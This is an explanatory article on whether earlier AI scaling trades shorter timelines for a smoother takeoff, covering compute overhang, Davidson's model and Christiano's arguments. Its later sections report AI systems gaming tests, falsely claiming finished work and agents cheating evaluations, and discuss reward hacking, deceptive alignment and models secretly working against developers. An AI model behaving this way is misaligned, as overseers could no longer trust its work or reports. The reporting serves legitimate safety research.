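# Trading shorter AI timelines for a smoother takeoff

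## What is being traded for what?

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence ask how soon very powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will keep improving once it is nearly there. A cautious person might want it to arrive late and improve gradually, but some AI developers and researchers have argued that these two goals conflict. They say that if companies spend heavily on AI now, powerful AI will come sooner, but the companies will also use up spare computing power that could otherwise fuel a sudden jump. The last and most dangerous stretch would then pass in smaller steps. Others answer that the years lost beforehand are worth more than any smoothing gained in exchange.

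### Timelines and takeoffs

In this debate, a timeline is the time from now until transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many writers refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from highly useful to far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts in calendar time. Writers define a slow takeoff differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Most people in the present debate call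 Bostrom's moderate takeoff slow. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even this slow takeoff would be a drastic change. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

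None of this determines when the takeoff starts. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, described a fast and a slow takeoff that share the same short timeline, in which AI fully automates scientific research in mid-2028. On the fast view, vastly superhuman AI follows within months and then needs only months, weeks or days to invent technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI still improves AI, but the loop needs robots and factories as well as software, so the change takes years.

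Smoothness is whether capabilities rise in small steps or in jumps, which is separate from how fast they rise. A takeoff can be smooth and fast if AI improves a little every week and is far beyond human ability after six months. It can also be slow and jumpy, with one large jump, several years of little or no progress, and then another jump.

Using "slow" to mean "smooth" has caused a good deal of confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that newcomers take "slow takeoff" to mean a long wait. Raemon weakly expected a smooth takeoff to mean a shorter wait on average, because each generation of AI helps to build the next one, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with two curves,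 where the gradual curve is higher than the sudden one at every point.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that transformative AI arrives in about four years on a short timeline and about fifteen on a long one, and that a slow takeoff lasts five years and a fast one six months. Early time is the time before the takeoff begins, and late time is the time during it.

| | Early time | Late time | Takeoff over after |
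|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, slow takeoff | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Short timeline, fast takeoff | 4 years | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| Long timeline, slow takeoff | 13 years | 5 years | 18 years |
| Long timeline, fast takeoff | 15 years | 6 months | 15.5 years |

With a short timeline and a slow takeoff, people see highly useful AI within two years and the takeoff is over in seven. With a long timeline and a fast takeoff, they wait fifteen years for highly useful AI, and the takeoff then lasts six months.

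### Altman's quadrant

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "many of us" think the safest of these four combinations is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Shorter timelines seemed easier to coordinate, he wrote, and also more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is the amount by which developers could quickly increase the computing power, or compute, behind leading AI systems if they chose to. A slower takeoff would in turn give people more time to work out by experiment how to make the systems safe, and more time to adapt.

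The passage is a single sentence and doesn't estimate how much time either side of the trade involves. The rest of the post explains why Altman valued gradual change. He wanted policymakers and institutions to live with weaker systems before stronger ones came, and he hoped that people could work out what they wanted from AI while the stakes were still low. OpenAI's listed principles included minimising situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". Altman expected the final stages to move quickly even after a slow start, and thought that the leading developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments.

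Altman runs a company that profits from scaling early, and a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post said they wouldn't be surprised if his reasoning were an after-the-fact justification of what he already wanted to do. The commenter found the idea that short timelines might help coordination "not completely crazy", but thought that ChatGPT had greatly sped up the race between companies, so OpenAI had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse. The suspicion about motive is a reason to examine Altman's premises closely, but it doesn't settle whether they are true. The objection about ChatGPT is more serious because it challenges coordination, one of his two reasons for expecting shorter timelines to lead to a slower takeoff.

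### The argument in four premises

The fullest version of the case comes from two people outside OpenAI. Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to write an account that Altman would recognise as his own view. They had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and filled many gaps themselves. Their argument comes down to four premises:

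1. A gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one.
2. A gradual takeoff is more likely if powerful AI comes sooner.
3. A month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it.
4. The late time gained outweighs the early time lost.

(They put the last two under one heading, but a person could accept that late months are precious and still think the price in early months too high.)

Hadshar and Lintz gave two kinds of reasons for the claim that a gradual takeoff is safer. Some concern duration, since a fast takeoff leaves society little time to respond to new capabilities or to coordinate once the danger is clear. Others concern smoothness. A jump can carry capabilities past whatever safety methods and rules exist at the time. Many safety plans also rely on using each generation of models to help align the next, meaning to get it to do what its developers intend, and a jump breaks this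 technique. The technique depends more on small steps than on many years, so it is a reason to prefer a smooth takeoff even if the takeoff is fast. Altman wrote only of a slow takeoff; Hadshar and Lintz added the word "continuous" because they thought it made the strongest case and was probably what he meant. The distinction matters for the trade because early scaling might make the steps smaller without making the takeoff longer.

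They also admitted that a gradual takeoff has a drawback, since it probably means that more companies and states hold powerful models than if one developer leapt far ahead. They thought a short timeline would partly offset this by keeping the lead with the few Western companies that held it in 2023, which they judged better able to coordinate on safety than whoever might replace them.

The argument that reaching advanced AI sooner would make takeoff more gradual assumes that coordination among a few cautious companies is easier now than it will be later, and that the compute overhang is plausibly smaller now. Time just before dangerous systems arrive is thought to be especially valuable because safety researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones, and because regulators and the public mostly react to AI they can already see.

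The weighing of gain against loss is simple arithmetic once the other quantities are in place. Let E be the early time lost, L the late time gained, and v the number of early months that one late month is worth. The trade pays when

v × L > E.

In the table above, moving from the long timeline with a fast takeoff to the short timeline with a slow one loses thirteen early years and gains four and a half late ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a late year is worth more than about 2.9 early years. But early scaling only shifts the odds of a slow takeoff. Suppose it brings the takeoff forward by two years and raises the chance of a slow one from 50 to 70 percent. The expected gain is then 20 percent of four and a half years, or 0.9 late years, so a late year must be worth more than about 2.2 early ones.

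If the takeoff is slow on both timelines, choosing the short one loses eleven early years and gains nothing, so no value of v makes the trade worthwhile. Hadshar and Lintz conceded that if a slow, continuous takeoff were equally available on both timelines, the long one would seem to "strictly dominate" the short one, with just as much time during the takeoff and more before it. Their case therefore requires that waiting make a slow takeoff less likely.

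The claim is that if companies scale later, this causes the takeoff itself to go faster or in bigger jumps, whatever date it ends. In the comments on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, one participant took another to be making a weaker claim, that if the takeoff must finish on a fixed date, such as 29 August 2047, a later start makes it shorter. The other replied that this was not what they meant.

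Cotra noted that people who expect slower takeoffs probably also expect longer timelines, which seems to conflict with the idea that shorter timelines can bring a smoother takeoff. The two claims are compatible. If powerful AI is hard to build, both the wait and the takeoff will be longer, so forecasts of the two will move together. But a developer needs to know what happens when spending rises and difficulty stays the same, and a correlation across forecasts is little evidence about that.

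A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post doubted that companies can control takeoff speed, writing that it depends mostly on the technology and that OpenAI cannot just choose a slow takeoff. The same discussion includes a calculation in favour of acceleration, based on two imagined worlds. In the first, where the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, humanity's chance of survival is 1 percent if companies hold back and 0 percent if they accelerate. In the second, where overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent with restraint.

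The figures are guesses, and the result depends heavily on one of them. With these numbers, acceleration is the better choice if the overhang world has more than about a 2 percent chance, because survival in the other, harder world is very unlikely whatever anyone does. If the chance of survival under restraint in that harder world were 30 percent instead of 1, acceleration would be better only if the overhang world had more than a 40 percent chance. So someone who thinks extra early years could rescue a hard world has much more to lose from the trade, even if they agree about overhangs.

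Hadshar and Lintz also claimed that humanity can safely get through a short timeline with a slow takeoff, though they said they understood this part least because they have no technical expertise. This claim is separate from the trade, since even the safest available path could be very dangerous. Neither of them "fully buys" the overall case, but they found it stronger than they had expected. They thought agreement would depend on several questions, including how hard alignment is, whether anyone can slow AI down without adding to the overhang, and whether the overhang grows or shrinks with time.

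### Two senses of "overhang"

That last question can't be answered until people agree on what "compute overhang" means. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post, found no consensus definition. Its author asked some friends, and a plurality took the term to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless because, with good enough methods, very little hardware would be enough. The post instead proposed the definition closest to the one above, that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs (a training run is the long computation that produces a model). AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes another use of the term, in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software for them arrives. A commenter elsewhere on the AI Impacts blog estimated, very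 roughly, that GPT-4 was trained on about 10,000 chips and runs on about 8. If similar figures held for the first powerful system, the company that developed it could run over a thousand copies at once on the chips used to train it.

Even people who use "overhang" only for the size of training runs sometimes mean the room left to scale now and sometimes the room that builds up while something holds scaling back.

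Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million and its developer could raise $10 billion. The developer could then scale up its training compute by a factor of 100. Now suppose a rule freezes training runs at their present size for six years while the price of compute halves every two years. At the end of the freeze, $10 billion buys eight times as much compute, so the developer could scale up by a factor of 800.

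One person says that a short timeline is dangerous because the overhang is large, so if someone finds the recipe for transformative AI tomorrow, they can make the next training run a hundred times bigger almost at once. Another says that delay is dangerous because it makes the overhang larger. Both are right about this example, but they use "overhang" in different senses. Altman's phrase about short timelines and less overhang is puzzling in the first sense but natural in the second, where the comparison is with a world that started scaling later.

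The substantive disagreement is about whether companies would use up the factor of 100 before transformative AI arrives. If they would, early scaling leaves little in reserve when the takeoff begins. If transformative AI arrives when they have used only a tenth of it, early scaling will have shortened the timeline and still left an overhang. There is also a software overhang, meaning algorithmic improvements that are within reach but undiscovered, which could produce a jump even after developers have spent every available dollar on chips.

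An overhang does not lead to a jump by itself, either. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training compute would lead to a jump only if two conditions hold. First, the cap has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way around it. Second, progress has to catch up, at least largely, with where it would have been without the cap, rather than resume at its old rate from where it stopped. The post places the truth somewhere between catching up and resuming at the old rate, but leaves open where. A full catch-up is less likely because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next.

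## Why would getting there sooner make the takeoff more gradual?

Altman's remark about a smaller compute overhang depends on what drives AI progress and how quickly each driver can change. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson expressed this as a multiplication:

effective compute = software × hardware price-performance × spending.

Spending is what a developer pays for the computing in its largest training run, and hardware price-performance is the number of calculations a dollar buys. Software means the quality of the training algorithms, so if it doubles, each calculation achieves what two did before. Davidson assumed that an AI system's capability depends on the product of these three factors, regardless of which one grows. His model leaves out training data and can't represent a jump from a single surprising discovery.

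### Why spending can surge

The three factors have grown at very different rates. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs had risen by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year over the previous decade. About 0.5 orders of magnitude came from spending, 0.4 from better algorithms, and only 0.1 from cheaper computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed survey of the science, gives similar figures. Since 2010, the compute used to train notable systems has grown about fourfold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys has grown only about 1.35-fold. The remaining growth, roughly threefold a year, came mainly from investment.

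Hardware takes years to improve because engineers have to design better chips and manufacturers have to learn to make them. A developer can raise spending much faster, by moving money or by taking a larger share of the chips that already exist. Davidson guessed that once investors and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run could triple every year. He expected the world's total spending on computing to double only about every three years.

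But the share can't keep tripling. In a simplified version of Davidson's model that ignores AI's contribution to AI research, the effective compute of the largest run grows about fivefold a year while the share is rising and about 2.5-fold a year once the share reaches its limit. When he wrote, Davidson thought the share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, and that by 2030 only one or two would remain.

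Developers may run out of money, electricity or customers long before they run out of chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation will probably cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If these investments don't bring in revenue, companies may cut back sharply, and further progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

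*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models how much a developer of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can profitably spend on training. In its model, that amount can grow exponentially as long as hardware or algorithms keep improving and training data doesn't run short. If hardware stopped improving, the recent fivefold yearly growth in training spending would be too fast to maximise profit, even on the most favourable assumptions. Physical limits may be further away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs can use roughly 10,000 times more compute before they meet power and other constraints, which will probably happen well within a decade.

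There is a ceiling on spending, but it moves and nobody knows exactly where it is. Developers who spend less than the ceiling can close the gap quickly, but only once. The case for early scaling is that they should close it before the takeoff, while AI systems are still weak.

### Christiano's $10 billion and $1 billion

Paul Christiano made this argument in January 2023, while defending his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Critics said the method had hastened the arrival of dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that holding it back would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then changed course abruptly when they realised their mistake.

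He thought the same was true of training runs. He wrote that slowing their growth will make scaling faster later, starting from a lower level of spending. He thought a world where the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion would be "significantly better" than one where they cost $1 billion.

The more expensive run may be preferable because it leaves the developer less room to increase spending afterward. Suppose spending can't exceed $100 billion, and competition pushes it to that ceiling within two years of the decisive run's success. If that run cost $10 billion, spending rises tenfold, or about 3.2-fold a year. If it cost $1 billion, spending rises a hundredfold, or tenfold a year.

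The run is cheaper in the $1 billion world because hardware and software kept improving while spending lagged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that algorithmic efficiency in training improves about threefold a year. Combined with the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in hardware, this means a dollar buys roughly four times as much effective compute as it did the year before. At that rate, the cost of a given system falls tenfold in about 20 months, so the $1 billion run happens about 20 months after the $10 billion one.

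| | $10 billion world | $1 billion world |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive run happens | now | 20 months later |
| Yearly growth in spending, until the ceiling | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute, until the ceiling | 13-fold | 40-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute, after the ceiling | 4-fold | 4-fold |

Early scaling slows the fastest period of growth, but that growth is still rapid. Even in the $10 billion world, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year until spending reaches the ceiling, slightly faster than it grew over the past decade by Davidson's figures.

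Christiano gave a further reason to expect that faster progress now means slower progress later. Impressive AI attracts money, but training people and building products still take time, and chips improve at their own pace. So bringing one of these forward by a year brings the whole process forward by less than a year. He claimed only that this effect offsets much of the apparent harm from speeding up, and elsewhere in 2023 he wrote that faster progress at that point was probably harmful on balance.

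One researcher who replied to him had studied advances in AI and other technologies and found that a large advance seemed to make no difference to the rate of progress afterwards. If that were generally true, going faster now wouldn't slow progress later. But the work was unpublished and used a small data set and no rigorous statistics. The researcher also warned that technologies whose growth was about to level off might behave differently, and Christiano's argument is about spending that is approaching a limit.

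### Fewer and more cautious developers

Altman's other reason was that shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier. On this argument, the takeoff is slower because developers agree to slow it, whether or not they still have room to increase their spending. Hadshar and Lintz hoped for coordination among the few Western companies that led in 2023, most of which accepted that AI could be dangerous and supported safety work. Training also needed so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was doing it, though that might change.

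They thought that over time commercial incentives might grow stronger, new companies might catch up, and staff might leave existing companies to start others. They expected coordination between Chinese and Western developers to be harder, for cultural and geopolitical reasons. Some people apply a similar argument to attempts to slow AI down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the worry that criticism will mostly discourage the most careful companies and leave the reckless ones to get there first.

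The expectation that the field would become more crowded was only partly right. Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier at $500 million a run, and scale may give those that can a second advantage. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some algorithmic improvements work only, or work best, in very large training runs. Companies at the frontier have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers have improved much less, at a rate closer to that of hardware progress. This favours early scaling, because hardware would get cheaper during a long pause and more companies could catch up.

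In 2026 there are still only a handful of leading developers, but the group has changed. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were both founded in 2023. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these trail the leading American models, but the lag is short enough to weaken an agreement among the leaders. The leaders no longer control the pace if they stop for longer than the followers need to catch up.

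Early scaling may itself attract competitors. One of Christiano's critics blamed ChatGPT for the race between companies, and worried that more companies would enter the field and that regulation would become harder. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had helped people's beliefs about language models catch up with what the models could do, and that this would have happened soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. Another participant thought the race might even help regulation, because large companies often support rules they can afford and their smaller rivals can't.

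If Christiano was right, the release did little to change who would compete, and Altman's point about coordination still holds. If his critic was right, early scaling ended the favourable conditions that were supposed to justify it. In either case, Hadshar and Lintz were describing 2023. Someone who makes the same argument in 2026 has to show that coordination is easier now than it will be in, say, 2030, and strong Chinese developers make that harder to show than it was in 2023.

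### When does a short timeline leave a large overhang?

A commenter on Altman's post took "compute overhang" to mean the room left to scale now, and objected that if transformative AI came very soon, developers would still be far from the limit of what they could spend. Someone replied that Altman probably meant the room that builds up during a delay, since after ten years without work on AI, even a laptop might be enough to run a powerful system. The commenter accepted this but found the wording confusing, because a ten-year timeline could mean that researchers work the whole time and need ten years to succeed, or that they stop for ten years and then succeed almost at once. The overhang builds up much more in the second case.

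Davidson's results support the commenter. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he concluded that the easier AGI is to build, the faster the takeoff will be, because the gap between highly useful AI and AGI is smaller and developers are using only a small share of the world's chips when they start to close it. A rapid increase in that share is central to the scenarios where the takeoff lasts less than a year.

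His median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ calculations, and on that basis he put the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at about 25 percent. With a median of about 10³¹, which would mean a much shorter timeline, he put the chance at about 40 percent.

But these figures compare easy technology with hard technology, whereas Christiano compared early and late spending on the same technology. We can see when his argument works by returning to the two worlds and treating the decisive run as the start of the takeoff. Davidson's best guess was that the takeoff requires a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, though he thought anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold was plausible. The table uses his best guess and the bottom of his range.

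| | $10 billion world | $1 billion world |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | now | month 20 |
| If it needs 10,000-fold: how long it lasts | 60 months | 40 months |
| If it needs 10,000-fold: when it ends | month 60 | month 60 |
| If it needs 10-fold: how long it lasts | 11 months | 7 months |
| If it needs 10-fold: when it ends | month 11 | month 27 |

Altman and Christiano are right when the takeoff needs a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, because it then ends on the same date in both worlds. By that date, spending has reached $100 billion in both, and hardware and software have been improving for the same length of time, so effective compute is the same. Early scaling only moves the start of the takeoff, which leaves 20 fewer months before it and adds 20 months during it. The trade is worthwhile if a month during the takeoff is worth even slightly more than a month before it.

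When the takeoff needs only a tenfold increase, it ends in both worlds before spending reaches the ceiling. Early scaling still takes 20 months off the time before the takeoff but adds only three or four months to the takeoff itself, so a late month would have to be worth about six early ones for the trade to be worthwhile. The commenter is right in this case, because the developer in the $10 billion world has a smaller reserve but still more than enough to get through the takeoff quickly.

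The disagreement is therefore about whether spending would reach its ceiling before the takeoff ended even if nobody scaled early. If it would, early scaling shortens the period before the takeoff and lengthens the takeoff itself. If spending could keep rising at the same rate indefinitely, making a year's progress early would bring every later milestone forward by a year, and the takeoff would be just as steep.

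These calculations leave out any help that AI gives to AI research, which more detailed models include when they estimate the smoothing. Including it would weaken the case for early scaling, because the $10 billion world has powerful AI for 20 months longer and so its takeoff would probably end before month 60.

The calculations also assume that software improves equally fast in both worlds. If many algorithmic gains depend on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, slower spending would also slow software. The decisive run in the late-scaling world would then cost more than $1 billion or happen more than 20 months later, and the overhang would be smaller. On the other hand, some methods that look useless in small training runs might work in large ones, and a developer that scaled up quickly could find several of them in a short time.

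The $500 million figure gives some idea of how far spending was from its limit in early 2026. A ceiling of $100 billion would be 200 times higher, and developers would need almost five years to reach it if spending tripled each year. If transformative AI arrives before then, developers will still be able to increase spending a lot, as the commenter said. They would reach the ceiling sooner if it were lower. They would also reach it sooner if spending grew faster, unless the demand for chips led manufacturers to build more of them and raised the ceiling too.

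The ceiling also depends partly on what people believe about AI. Investors who doubt that AI will be profitable may refuse to fund a $10 billion run, then offer far more once a system can do a fifth of all cognitive work. In Davidson's model, this change of mind happens when AI could readily automate about 6 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. If most of the money comes only then, scaling up to the earlier limit would do little to prevent a surge. This is why Christiano cared about people underestimating AI as well as the size of training runs. Products that show what AI can already do may persuade investors earlier, while the systems are weaker, though they also bring the takeoff closer.

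## Is a month during the takeoff worth more than a month before it?

At best, early scaling trades months before the takeoff for months during it, as with the 20 months in the example above. Whether that is a good trade depends on what people can do with a month at each time, which differs between kinds of work. A researcher looking for a failure that only powerful systems have can make little progress before the takeoff, while a university that wants fifty safety researchers ready when the takeoff begins needs the earlier months to train them.

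### Learning from systems that can fail

Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to come from people working with systems much closer to posing a risk than those of early 2023. Researchers can observe failures in such systems that they could otherwise only argue about. He mentioned reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because that serves some other goal.

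His own career somewhat supports this. In 2017 he tried training a language model on human feedback, using the designs of the time, and the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. He later expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

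In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a more general reason for waiting, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so people who start early may work on the wrong risk, take the wrong approach to the right one, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

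A gradual takeoff would also bring more people into alignment research. If powerful AI arrives suddenly, the danger won't look much more obvious beforehand than it does now, and people who already worry about extinction will do most of the research. If it arrives gradually, companies will run into versions of the same problems in products they are trying to sell, and will pay engineers to fix them, though they will have less reason to look for failures that customers don't notice.

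Hadshar and Lintz thought the best time for regulation is after companies have deployed very powerful systems and before anyone has built AGI, because governments need a concrete problem and then need time to draft, approve and enforce rules. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and in 2022 OpenAI was still lobbying European officials not to classify such general-purpose systems as high-risk under the European Union's planned AI Act. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 put them in a separate category, which lawmakers had added late. At that pace, a law prompted by the first events of a takeoff would help only if the takeoff lasted for years. Stretching a takeoff from 40 months to 60 might leave enough time for such a law, but stretching it from 7 months to 11 would not, unless governments moved at emergency speed.

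The public adapts to AI largely by using it. People find out what it's good for and learn to recognise the harm it can do, and each release gives them another chance to find problems while they are small. Hadshar and Lintz compared the process to coevolution. But people can only adapt if capabilities stay fairly stable for a while. If capabilities change every few weeks, habits suited to one system may be out of date before most people have formed them. A few more years before the takeoff would let today's tools spread through the economy first.

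### Which failures need capable models?

Frontier models have since provided some of the evidence that Christiano was waiting for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests of such behaviour. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. The tendency appears to grow as tasks get harder. Researchers could hardly have studied this behaviour in GPT-3, because it couldn't attempt long programming jobs.

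Many other failures turn up in small models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of them, including reward hacking, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and deception (stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false). All ten appeared in open-weight models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The smallest of these models will run on a laptop. So people could have studied simple forms of these failures without anyone building a frontier system.

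The simple forms may not be the dangerous ones, though. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that some failures have no tests yet because they are new in frontier models or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write tests. Christiano's claim is strongest for these kinds of failures.

### Can each generation of AI align the next?

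Late months would also be worth more if AI did much of the alignment research. Hadshar and Lintz describe the reasons for hoping it could. Building AI that can help with alignment should be much easier than solving alignment, checking alignment research should be much easier than doing it, and narrow systems that aren't themselves dangerous should be enough for the job.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help build their successors can help alignment researchers as much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that their agents outperformed human researchers.

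The study of ten failures, published in August 2026, was a broader test. For each failure, Chen and colleagues ran five Claude Opus 4.8 agents in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the small target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received scores on three to five standard tests and tried again, using what the other agents had found. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from copying a stronger model's behaviour into the target. The rules also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the target's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

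The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across runs, while the average human proposal closed 20 percent. The best human proposal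 did much better than the average one, and the agents' best method beat it by only 20 percent.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas. The study is better evidence about scale and cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

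A smaller experiment came closer to the hope of one generation of models aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 is the slightly weaker model on a broad index of capability. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

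The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one technique from a 2023 paper, and removing the literature survey lowered their performance by nearly nine percentage points, although that comparison rests on one run with the survey and one without. They also needed the benchmarks. Before an agent can reduce deception, someone has to decide what counts as deception and build a test that detects it. A late month is therefore productive partly because of the ideas and tests developed in earlier months.

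Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute dispute the claim that checking alignment research is easy, arguing that some research tasks have no clear standard of success and that people's judgement about them is systematically wrong. Two examples are deciding what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one, and combining many uncertain findings into a single estimate of whether the next system is safe.

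An example with invented numbers shows how combining studies can go wrong. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the next system is secretly working against its developers, and ten studies each halve the odds of this. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that no single study contains a mistake, but all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and they would look just as reassuring if it were. The chance is then about 9 percent.

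Agents make research errors harder to catch. Those trained on the same data tend to make the same errors, and training them for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. In most sciences later results expose such mistakes, but in AI research a company may deploy the flawed system first. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. They warn that an agent more intent on its score could tamper with the evaluation. If people can't check what agents produce as fast as they produce it, much of the extra research from a month during the takeoff is wasted or does harm.

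### Work that takes years however many people do it

One alignment researcher's toy model illustrates the kind of work that early scaling threatens most. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step in a piece depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces. In the model this is fatal, even if the earlier scaling gets all 900 person-years of parallel work done.

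Nobody has measured the real proportions. The researcher expects theory to be the slow part, because fields often build on subtly bad concepts until a new generation, trained on those concepts, finds better ones. The researcher also doubts that adding people helps much, since skilled newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research direction instead of speeding up someone else's.

Christiano's work on human feedback had a shorter chain of the same kind. He first wrote about it in 2015, and OpenAI published the first experiments after he joined in 2017. His colleagues finished their first language-model project in 2019 and then had to polish the method before anyone could use it in products. Some of these steps took more than twice as long as he had expected. He also argues that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solutions.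 So although he favours late time, he too thinks that some of the work has to happen in order.

Critics of the toy model reply that its best examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering speeds up greatly when more people join, as it did in wartime. Alignment may not yet be a well-defined engineering problem, but it could become one. AI might also shorten the chains. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that automated researchers could add to the workforce and also get better at choosing promising research much faster than a person can.

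It's harder to see how AI would shorten the time people need to change their minds. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win wide acceptance. A safety method protects the world only if everyone able to build a dangerous system understands and uses it. In one exchange about safety research, a participant said that bias in machine learning had become close to a consensus concern in about five years. Another replied that the field still had nothing like the settled and legally binding practice of bridge engineering.

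The results of recruiting and training compound over years. Ord thought that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. The effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement that has supplied many AI safety researchers, has grown by roughly 10 to 25 percent a year. If the safety field grew at that rate and the takeoff came 20 months sooner, the field would be 15 to 31 percent smaller when the takeoff began. It would probably grow faster during the takeoff because the danger would be easier to see, but new people would still have to learn the subject.

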